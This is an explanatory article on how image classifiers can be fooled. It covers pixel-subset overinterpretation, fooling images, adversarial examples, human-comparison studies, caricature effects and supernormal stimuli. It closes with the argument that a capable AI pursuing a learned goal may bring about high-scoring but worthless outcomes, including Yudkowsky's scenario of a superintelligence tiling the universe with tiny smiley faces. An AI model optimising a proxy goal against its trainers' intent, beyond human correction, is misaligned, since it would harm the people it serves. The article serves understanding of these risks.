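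The networks were slightly more confident on the best 5% of pixels than on the whole picture. This can happen because some pixels count against the label. In the five-pixel example, the bird counts against "ship", and the search removes it first.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the chosen pixels to test whether those pixels contain information that other networks can learn. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 10.

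| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole pictures | whole pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| whole pictures | chosen 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| whole pictures | random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| chosen 5% | chosen 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The new networks were almost as accurate as the old ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns from the dataset, which a network can use without learning what a ship looks like.

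The experiment supports this less well than it seems to. For both training and test pictures, the original network processed the whole picture and then kept the pixels that best supported its own answer, so the choice of pixels conveys that answer. New ResNet20 networks reached 94.9% accuracy when trained and tested on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, compared with 92.5% on whole pictures. If the selection passed on the answers of a more accurate network, that would explain why 5% of a picture gave better results than all of it.

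Random pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained on them were right about half the time, so scattered pixels contain a good deal of information, but much less than the 95% suggests. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network reached 71.4% with a chosen 10% of the pixels and 64.5% with a random 10%, compared with 77.2% for whole pictures. That 10% is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 95-by-95-pixel picture, so high accuracy is less surprising on ImageNet.

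Other networks trained on whole pictures mostly misclassified the subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another with the same design and different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that many different rules can classify CIFAR-10, and that each network learns its own. The search may also be partly responsible, because there are roughly $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a search guided by one network's confidence can find combinations that work only for that network.

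Four volunteers also classified pixel subsets from 100 pictures. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The retrained copy scored only a few points higher than the volunteers on the 5% subsets, so the volunteers' low score does not by itself show a large gap between people and machines. These subsets were of little use to any observer except the network that chose the pixels.

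### Sufficient, necessary and used

The network in the example uses the ship as well as the sky, even though the sky pixel alone is sufficient for "ship". The bow and stern add 4 points to the whole picture's score, and the sky adds only 3. The bow and stern are also sufficient together, with a confidence of 0.982. Backward selection missed them because it follows only one path.

A set of pixels is necessary if masking only that set brings the confidence below the threshold. With the sky masked, the confidence is still 0.971, and with the bow and stern masked it is 0.924. The picture therefore contains two separate sufficient sets, neither of which is necessary. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses "necessary" in a weaker, local sense, where a part is necessary to a particular sufficient set if removing it makes that set insufficient. The stern is necessary in this sense to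 the set of bow and stern, although it is not necessary in the whole picture.

The features a network uses are those that produce its answer when the whole picture is present. In the example, the formula shows that all five pixels contribute. Real networks have no such simple formula, and neither sufficiency nor necessity is enough to determine which features they use. If either of two eyes is enough for the answer "face", covering one eye does not change the answer, so a test that covers one patch at a time would wrongly suggest that neither eye matters.

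Measuring how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a pixel does not settle it either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) points out that a pixel can strongly affect the output even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image. Carter and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet, where the search often removed the most influential pixels by such a measure among the first.

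Carter and colleagues sometimes conclude too quickly that a network uses certain pixels because those pixels are sufficient for its classification. On ImageNet, sufficient subsets often lay outside the object, such as bamboo for a giant panda, sky for a traffic light, and the plate and table for a pizza. Many subsets also clustered along the picture's edges, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds". But on CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search found subsets near the edges where the original version had not, for the same networks. ResNet20's subsets seemed to favour the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties, and they mostly moved to the centre when it broke ties at random. The location of a subset thus depends partly on the search. Showing that a network relies on bamboo would require replacing the bamboo in an otherwise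 normal photograph and checking whether the score for "panda" falls.

### Inputs unlike any in training

A picture with 95% of its pixels masked looks like nothing in the training set, so a network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network classifies photographs. Masking also adds information. Khadka and colleagues note that a neutral pixel value is hard to define, and a flat grey area could itself count as evidence for fog or a wall. They avoid this problem by setting parts of the network's internal activity to zero, which is a natural value for "absent" there.

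Networks trained on whole pictures did no better than guessing when shown a random 5% of the pixels, while networks of the same design trained on such pixels got about half right. The ordinary networks failed to use the information in those pixels because they had never trained on masked pictures. Masking can therefore make a network appear to need more of a picture than the task requires. Searching for the subset of pixels that gives the highest confidence could instead make a network appear to need less, by finding odd combinations that would have little influence in a normal photograph.

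Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a random 20% of the pixels masked. These networks needed larger subsets to reach the same confidence. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, and fell by 1 to 3 points on clean ones. The researchers take the larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation. However, the subsets would also be larger if the training had only made the networks' responses to masked pixels less erratic. In that case, some of the original effect came from the masking rather than from the rule the networks apply to photographs.

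## Fooling images and adversarial examples

A sufficient pixel subset contains only pixels from a real photograph, but a search that can set every pixel to any value can also produce images unrelated to the class. A fooling image is one that a network assigns to a class with high confidence even though people find it meaningless or unrelated to that class, such as coloured static that a network labels "armadillo". An adversarial example is an ordinary image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network changes its answer. In a well-known case, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but a network labels it "gibbon".

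Fooling images show that the network's concept of an armadillo includes images that don't fit the intended concept. The altered panda shows that the network's concept of a panda also misses some images that belong in it.

### How the searches work

Gradient ascent on a class score is ordinary training turned around. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas gradient ascent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It begins with some picture $x_0$, often grey or random. A standard calculation gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the score $s_c$ for class $c$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates is the gradient $\nabla_x s_c$. The program changes each pixel in proportion to its rate,

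$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x s_c(x_k),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this until the network is confident.

Suppose a picture has three pixels and its score is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1x_3$. If all three pixels start at 0.5, the score is 0.55 and the gradient is $(3, -2, 0.1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the pixels move to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.51, and the score rises to 1.85. In a real network the rates depend on the picture, so the program recalculates them after every step. (The same procedure can look for the most face-like image, which matters in a dispute about the goals of AI systems, or for the picture that makes a single unit inside the network respond most.)

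An adversarial example also needs a limit on how far the picture may change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, call the change $\delta$ and measure its size as $\lVert\delta\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Each step raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the correct label $y$, and then shrinks the change if it has outgrown a budget $\epsilon$:

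$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big).$$

To steer the network towards one particular wrong label, the program lowers the loss for that label instead.

Tiny changes can be enough to fool a network because a picture has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose a score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 15. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. Real networks behave roughly like such a sum for small changes to any one picture. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists this "local linearity" among several rival explanations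 of adversarial examples.

Evolutionary search makes random changes to an image, runs the network on each changed version, and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence. It takes many more trials than gradient-based search but needs only the network's outputs.

### Confident answers about meaningless patterns

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, first showed how easily such images fool networks. They used evolutionary search on two convolutional networks, LeNet trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The search kept the best image found so far for each class and replaced it whenever a mutated image scored higher for that class.

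Nguyen and colleagues evolved two kinds of image, irregular and regular. In the irregular images, each pixel mutated independently, which produced static. For the regular images, the program evolved a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had used such formulas to breed recognisable pictures on a website called Picbreeder, and the researchers had hoped that their own images would be recognisable too.

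LeNet soon gave both static and regular patterns a median confidence of 99.99%, although the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about as high as for real photographs. Gradient ascent also produced images that were mostly unrecognisable but received 99.99% confidence.

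Many of the regular patterns make some sense once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search rewards whatever sets a class apart from the other 999, so the rest of the object need not appear. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding evidence. They inferred that networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. The experiment supports this inference less strongly than it supports the claim that extra copies add evidence, because a network could add up parts and still respond to their arrangement in a normal photograph.

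A confidence of 99.99% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends only on how far one class score lies above the others. A score 17 points above 999 equal scores produces that confidence, whether the values are 20 and 3 or −20 and −37. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including the vast regions that contain no photographs, and can be very confident far from any boundary between classes. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount its answer in those regions.

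Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class. This did not work for digits. After 15 rounds of evolving images and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but new ones still reached 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, adding 9,000 regular patterns as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder into the new class, so it had apparently learned to detect the style of these images, whether or not they were recognisable.

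### Newer models

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, with longer searches. It also evolved a third kind of image, a black square with a few scattered coloured dots. The table gives the median confidence, in percent, over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Regular patterns | Static | Sparse dots | Pixels changed for the dots |
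|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 3.6 |

AlexNet's confidence in static had been low because the search was too short. With about six times as many trials per class, its median confidence rose from around 26% to 99.9%. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was the most accurate type of network tested but usually the easiest to fool.

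Retraining with a "fooling" class helped little, except that it lowered ResNet-50's median confidence in newly evolved static to 2.6%. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which can reweight a network's existing features but not replace them, so their result doesn't contradict the large improvement that Nguyen and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

CLIP, which matches pictures with texts, accepts such images too, but the match can be fragile. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty images for which the chosen target typically ranked first among 1,000 candidates. For ImageNet targets, the rank fell to 23rd after ordinary JPEG compression and to 119th after a crop to 90%. The pixels were adjusted to suit one exact input, so the match is weak evidence of what CLIP would accept more generally. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports that images optimised to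 match a text lost 63% of their CLIP score when converted to greyscale, whereas the original images lost 8.5%.

An experiment can also start from a real picture and remove what people recognise in it without changing the network's answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a network remained 100% accurate on such images, while the accuracy of CLIP, which stood in for human viewers, fell to 24% for small CIFAR-10 pictures and 33% for ImageNet pictures, where guessing would give 10%. Equally strong random noise left CLIP at 61% on the ImageNet pictures, so the changes removed more recognisable content than the noise did. Using CLIP this way is a weak point because it assigns specific meanings to nearly blank images.

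Unlike a classifier, a model that answers in words can describe an image without naming an object. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4V, an older model, received a photograph full of random noise and reported noise patterns. Such models can still be confidently wrong. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became blurrier, a Claude model placed it at Lake Como with 75% confidence. Nobody had optimised these images against the models, so they are only indirect evidence about fooling images.

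### Whether the learned concept is alien

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that people may think they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

Fooling images prove that the learned concept differs from the intended one, but it is harder to tell how much the two differ on other images. The search selects the images that the network handles worst from a huge number of possible images, and nobody can run gradient ascent on a person to see what the same search would find. The network also has to choose a label from its list, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no label for "coloured static".

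Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, raised another objection, that the labels may not be so strange. They told people that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess the name. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the regular patterns from Nguyen and colleagues, each with the machine's label and a random label from another pattern. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time. In later experiments, people chose between the machine's top two labels, picked from all 48 labels, or looked at other kinds of image.

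Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed their data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
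| patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| choose the static image that fits a label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| altered digits, 9 labels | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The first column can be high even when people nearly always disagree with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 images, two matches are enough to put someone above chance. The count also included half of the people with exactly one match, so about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on as many as half of the images.

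The average in those experiments is still about five times the chance level. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that this was because people used rough cues to rule out bad answers. An orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano does not look like a bagel, but it might also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. They tested this by offering people four labels for each of ten patterns. With three random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the three alternatives shared an obvious visual feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

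Some of this drop follows from the design. The researchers chose competing labels that they thought fitted the images, so other people were likely to find them plausible too. (Funke and colleagues cite these experiments to show how strongly the choice of images and labels can affect such comparisons.) But the network also had all those competing labels on its list and still gave its own label more than 99% confidence, so whatever made it single out "volcano" did not have the same effect on people.

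The choice of image matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each class. When Dujmović and colleagues used the pattern that people found most like its class, people agreed with the network well above chance. With the least similar pattern, agreement was below chance, although the network was equally confident in both. Agreement was at chance for static-like digits and for new static that the researchers generated to fool two ImageNet networks. They then tried 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels on offer were plausible.

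Zhou and Firestone never claimed that people spontaneously recognise these images. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. People make both judgements in pareidolia, but a single label cannot express both. The distinction is a good reply to anyone who infers from the label "bagel" that the network mistakes a yellow swirl for an actual bagel. It does not explain the images for which people see no resemblance at all.

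Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may fail to decipher some adversarial images because of the limits of the human eye. In the panda picture, some of the changes are too small for a monitor to display, so people's failure to see a gibbon reveals little about their concept of one. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produces both decipherable and indecipherable images, and that networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

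### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to adversarial changes because those changes contain real evidence. They define a feature as a function $g$ that gives every image a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ within a set of small changes $\Delta$:

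$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose two features are both +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If small changes to a picture can move the first feature by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.8 or more for dogs, so it is robust. If the same changes can move the second by 1.5, its value for a dog can drop to −0.5, which is evidence for "cat". Both features predict the label perfectly on unaltered pictures, so ordinary training has no basis for favoring the first.

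Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such non-robust features exist in real photographs by building a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person. For example, they changed a picture of a dog slightly, so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat" but a person still saw a dog, and gave it the label "cat". They then trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

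| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| normal pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| altered pictures, random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| altered pictures, fixed new label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing. With random labels, a little of the success could come from visible features, because even a small change can add a trace of them. But if every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learns to rely on the dog's visible features will label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The score of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, has to come from something in the small changes that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the class.

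Ilyas and colleagues tested on unaltered photographs, so their test pictures could not have contained clues to the old network's answers, whereas the selected pixels in Carter and colleagues' experiment may have.

Shared non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the mislabelled pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures.

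The theory does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows another source of error. They trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million examples, the network made no mistakes on ten million new points, but its boundary was slightly wrong in most directions, so a deliberate search could still find errors. The task contains no subtle texture to exploit, so these errors arose because the network had learned a slightly inaccurate version of the right rule.

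Where Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network's concept differs from the human one but is not a mistake about the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes this point about features that people cannot recognise but that are still useful for labelling natural pictures.

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training builds a preference for robust features into the loss function. Instead of the loss on each picture, it minimises the loss after the worst small change,

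$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each training picture, the program first searches for the change within the size limit that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. Relying on features that small changes can reverse leads to a higher loss on these pictures, so the network learns to rely on them less.

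Gaziv and colleagues asked whether people also use the features that remain. They trained versions of the network ResNet-50 with different budgets and then computed changes to pictures of nine kinds of animal. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine names. The changes could be as large as 30, on a scale where the greatest possible distance between two pictures is 388 and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of size 30 alters each number in the picture by roughly 8% of its range.

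Changes computed on an ordinary network hardly affected people, but when changes of size 30 were computed on a network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. According to Gaziv and colleagues, random changes up to the same size do not disrupt human recognition. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no effect either. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the change, and the network could be used to find directions that affect people.

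This is strong evidence of shared features, stronger than the guessing experiments provide, because people named the picture themselves and the network's predictions were correct for many targets. It also shows that distance in pixels is a poor measure of how much a picture has changed for a viewer. If a picture of a dog has been altered so that most people see a cat, it is hardly an adversarial example any more, because the viewers and the network have both changed their answers.

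The match was not complete, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second network of the same kind did. They also had to choose from nine names, so some may have picked "frog" only because it fitted better than the other eight. When the search began from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the images of some animals were often unconvincing.

It also does not follow that the two concepts agree everywhere. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for pictures on which adversarially trained networks disagree, as Golan and colleagues had done with digits. They searched among the outputs of an image generator so that the pictures would contain object-like forms rather than static. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, such as "lion" and "race car",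 for 1,008 pictures in total.

The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and none did clearly better than the rest. The average had to be about 50%, because every human answer matches exactly one of the two disagreeing networks, but an individual network could have scored much higher. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose answers matched the average person's would have scored about 86%. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so people were not just guessing. The networks stayed near 50% even on pictures about which all ten viewers agreed.

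Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, did better. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore specific to the network the search targets, but some remains for adversarially trained networks in general. Among the 17, robustness to adversarial changes did not predict agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only on images very close to natural photographs, and many of their pictures are not that close.

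A model may also resemble people in one respect but not in others. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a large set of vision models on many tests of similarity to human vision. The six tests that best tracked adversarial robustness all measured selectivity for texture.

Reznik and colleagues' networks were trained to resist image changes that were limited in how far each pixel value could move, whereas the networks that Gaziv and colleagues mainly used were trained with a limit on the total size of the change. Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained with the per-pixel limit were much less effective at changing what people see, so Gaziv and colleagues' best networks might agree with people more often on the 1,008 pictures.

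## Caricature and the most face-like image

Caricaturists exaggerate whatever sets a person apart. They make a long nose longer and a small chin smaller, and people often recognise the result at once even though no real face has those proportions. Psychologists have used such drawings to find out what people remember about a face, and the same method works on neural networks. Exaggeration taken to its limit becomes a search for the most face-like image possible. People who disagree about the dangers of advanced AI have argued over what that image would look like.

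### Exaggeration away from an average

Let $x$ be a list of measurements of one face and $m$ the same measurements of the average face. A caricature of strength $k$ is

$$x' = m + (1+k)(x - m).$$

Suppose the average nose is 50 mm long and the average distance between the eyes is 64 mm, and a man has a nose of 56 mm and eyes 60 mm apart. With $k = 0.5$, his nose grows to 59 mm and his eyes move to 58 mm apart. A negative $k$ gives an anticaricature, which is closer to the average. With $k = -0.5$, his nose is 53 mm long and his eyes are 62 mm apart. Measurements that are already average stay the same, so nobody has to decide beforehand what is distinctive about him.

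Susan Brennan wrote a program that applies this formula to line drawings. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used it to draw 18 members of a university psychology department, each with 37 lines. Twenty graduate students who knew these people then tried to name them.

| Drawing | Named correctly | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| anticaricature, 50% | 27% | 12.3 s |
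| accurate | 38% | 6.4 s |
| caricature, 50% | 33% | 3.2 s |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in speed were statistically significant. However, the times include only correct answers, and each student saw six drawings of each kind, so a student's time for one kind is typically based on about two faces. The students also chose the best likeness from seven versions of each face. Their choices averaged an exaggeration of about 16%, a level that none of the drawings had.

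People who had never met the sitters, by contrast, rated the accurate drawings highest. With a photograph in front of them or fresh in memory, they gave these drawings an average of 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for the 25% anticaricatures and 3.29 for the 25% caricatures. So the accurate drawings did match the sitters' faces, and the preference for exaggeration seems to require knowing the person. Rhodes and colleagues considered whether memory exaggerates what is distinctive about a face. A simpler explanation is that a caricature resembles other people less, so a viewer has fewer wrong names to rule out.

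Later work mostly supports the effect for drawings. *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes* summarises a series of studies in which people recognised caricatures at least as well as accurate images. *Visual processing of facial distinctiveness* found that 36% of participants recognised caricatures of famous people faster than accurate drawings, and 28% recognised them more accurately. Faces that were already distinctive needed less exaggeration. When the researchers left out the outer hairline, the version people chose as the best likeness was on average the accurate one.

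Exaggeration helps people recognise faces only up to a point, and with photographs the advantage can disappear. *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification* found no benefit in speed or accuracy, and exaggerating by 60% made people perform worse. Line drawings lack shading and hair colour, and exaggeration may partly make up for that. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reports that extremely exaggerated faces activate a part of the brain that normally responds to objects.

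### Supernormal stimuli

Some animals respond more strongly to an artificial object, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the natural one the response evolved for. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

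A chick in the nest gets fed if it pecks at thin, red, high-contrast things, because the only such thing around is a parent's bill. The rod has those features to a greater degree than a bill does. A zoologist who had only watched chicks with their parents might have thought they had a concept of "parent", because chicks following the simpler rule would behave the same way there.

A similar effect occurs in single brain cells. A program called XDREAM generates images, measures how strongly a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex fires at each, and uses those that produce the strongest firing to make the next round. *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, in Neuroscience News, reports that the final images made neurons fire more than any natural image the researchers had tried. One neuron repeatedly led to an image of a monkey's body with a red splotch near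 the neck, and the researchers realised that the monkey they were recording from lived next to one with a red collar. *Artificial intelligence reveals what neurons in the visual cortex prefer to look at*, also in Neuroscience News, reports that other neurons led to a small black square, or to a shapeless black form with orange below it.

This kind of search can reveal features, such as the red collar, that nobody would have thought to include in a set of test pictures. But a monkey's judgement depends on many neurons. An image that maximally activates one neuron might not activate the others, so the monkey won't necessarily mistake a black square for something else.

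### Caricatures in face-recognition networks

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, tested how face-recognition networks respond to exaggeration. Their main network had learned from 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. It turns each picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and two pictures probably show the same person if their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers applied the caricature formula to the shape and colouring of 140 laser-scanned heads. They made five versions of each head, with 25% to 125% of its difference from the average, and rendered each from five angles in two kinds of light, which gave 7,000 pictures.

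They measured accuracy as the probability that two pictures of the same person get a higher similarity than two pictures of different people. Guessing would give 0.5. They also tested a smaller network trained on about half a million photographs.

| Identity strength | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| main network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| smaller network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

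Accuracy increases with caricature across the table as a whole, as Hill and colleagues conclude, but nearly all of the increase occurs below 100%, where the heads are still anticaricatures. Going from an accurate head to a caricature did not measurably improve the main network's accuracy, which was already perfect, and raised the smaller network's by 0.002.

Some increase was also to be expected from the formula. If two heads $x_1$ and $x_2$ move away from the same average, then

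$$x_1' - x_2' = (1+k)(x_1 - x_2),$$

so with $k = 0.25$ every physical difference between them grows by a quarter. Almost any reasonable measure of similarity would then rate different people as less alike.

More informatively, pictures of the *same* caricatured head, taken from different angles, became slightly more similar instead of also drifting apart. At 25% strength, by contrast, the main network's output often grouped pictures by angle, lighting and gender instead of by person. The network also treated a caricature as nearly equivalent to the accurate head, much as people see the likeness in a distorted drawing. But the 75% anticaricature was nearly equivalent too, so there is no sign that the network is biased towards an exaggerated version. This suggests that caricatures can make faces easier to tell apart even if the observer's stored idea of a person is not exaggerated.

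In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested how two of these networks respond to altered faces. They either changed the spacing of the features, by moving the eyes apart or changing the distance between nose and mouth, or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Both kinds of change affected the networks' output, and changes of spacing affected it more. These networks are therefore unlikely to use a rule based only on the parts of a face, although the comparison between the two kinds of change depends on how far the researchers moved the parts.

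### Exaggerating what the network treats as distinctive

Hill and colleagues exaggerated features that a scanner had measured. A more direct test of the learned concept would exaggerate whatever the *network* treats as distinctive and then show the result to people. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal activity for a picture and $\bar\phi$ its average over many faces, the researcher would look for a picture $x'$ with

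$$\phi(x') \approx \bar\phi + (1+k)\big(\phi(x) - \bar\phi\big),$$

and make a series of pictures with increasing $k$.

If viewers say that the person looks more and more like himself, the network relies at least partly on features that people use. If they see a different person, or a normal face disappearing under static, the network relies on something else. Random changes of equal size would show whether any change that large has the same effect. Viewers should describe what they see in their own words instead of choosing from a short list. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment with animal pictures comes close to this test, and it worked only with adversarially trained networks.

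A caricature stays fairly close to a real face. Searching for the highest possible score removes that restriction, and a one-dimensional example shows what can happen. Suppose a classifier sees a single measurement $x$. Non-faces have values around 0 and faces have values around 4, both following a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the two groups are equally common. The best possible score for telling them apart is the logarithm of the odds,

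$$s(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 4x - 8.$$

A typical face, with $x = 4$, has a score of 8 and a confidence of 99.97%. Only about one face in a billion has an $x$ of 10 or more, yet an object with $x = 10$ has a score of 32, and the score keeps rising without limit as $x$ increases. This is not an error, because if an object with $x = 10$ must belong to one of the two groups, it is far more likely to be a face. But the highest scores go to the objects least like a *non-face*, and these may look nothing like a face either.

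A score that measured how common each value is among faces would peak at 4 instead. "The most face-like image" can therefore mean either the most typical face or the image that a classifier would label a face with the highest confidence. These can be very different pictures, and much of the dispute about AI is about which one matters.

### From high scores to learned goals

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who warn of AI catastrophe have no standard argument that critics can answer. The part of the case that concerns learned concepts is short enough to write out:

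1. An AI system that pursues a learned goal looks for the outcome that its learned scoring rule ranks highest.
2. The inputs that a learned rule ranks highest are usually not true instances of the intended concept, even if the rule is almost always right about ordinary inputs.
3. So a system that pursues a goal learned from examples may bring about something that scores extremely well and is worthless to the people who trained it.

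The conclusion also requires that the system can bring about the high-scoring outcome and that nobody stops it in time. In the one-dimensional example, a weak system that can only produce values between 2 and 5 would make faces at the upper end of the normal range. A system with the same scoring rule that can reach 10 would make something else. This is why the argument is mostly about systems much more capable than people.

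Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the idea in a 2008 essay with a famous thought experiment. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using the learned recogniser as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. These would satisfy the recogniser without making anyone happy, and they would take far fewer resources to make than happy people.

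Hibbard replied in 2006 that this assumed an absurdly bad recogniser. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and no such machine would confuse a person with a molecular drawing of a face.

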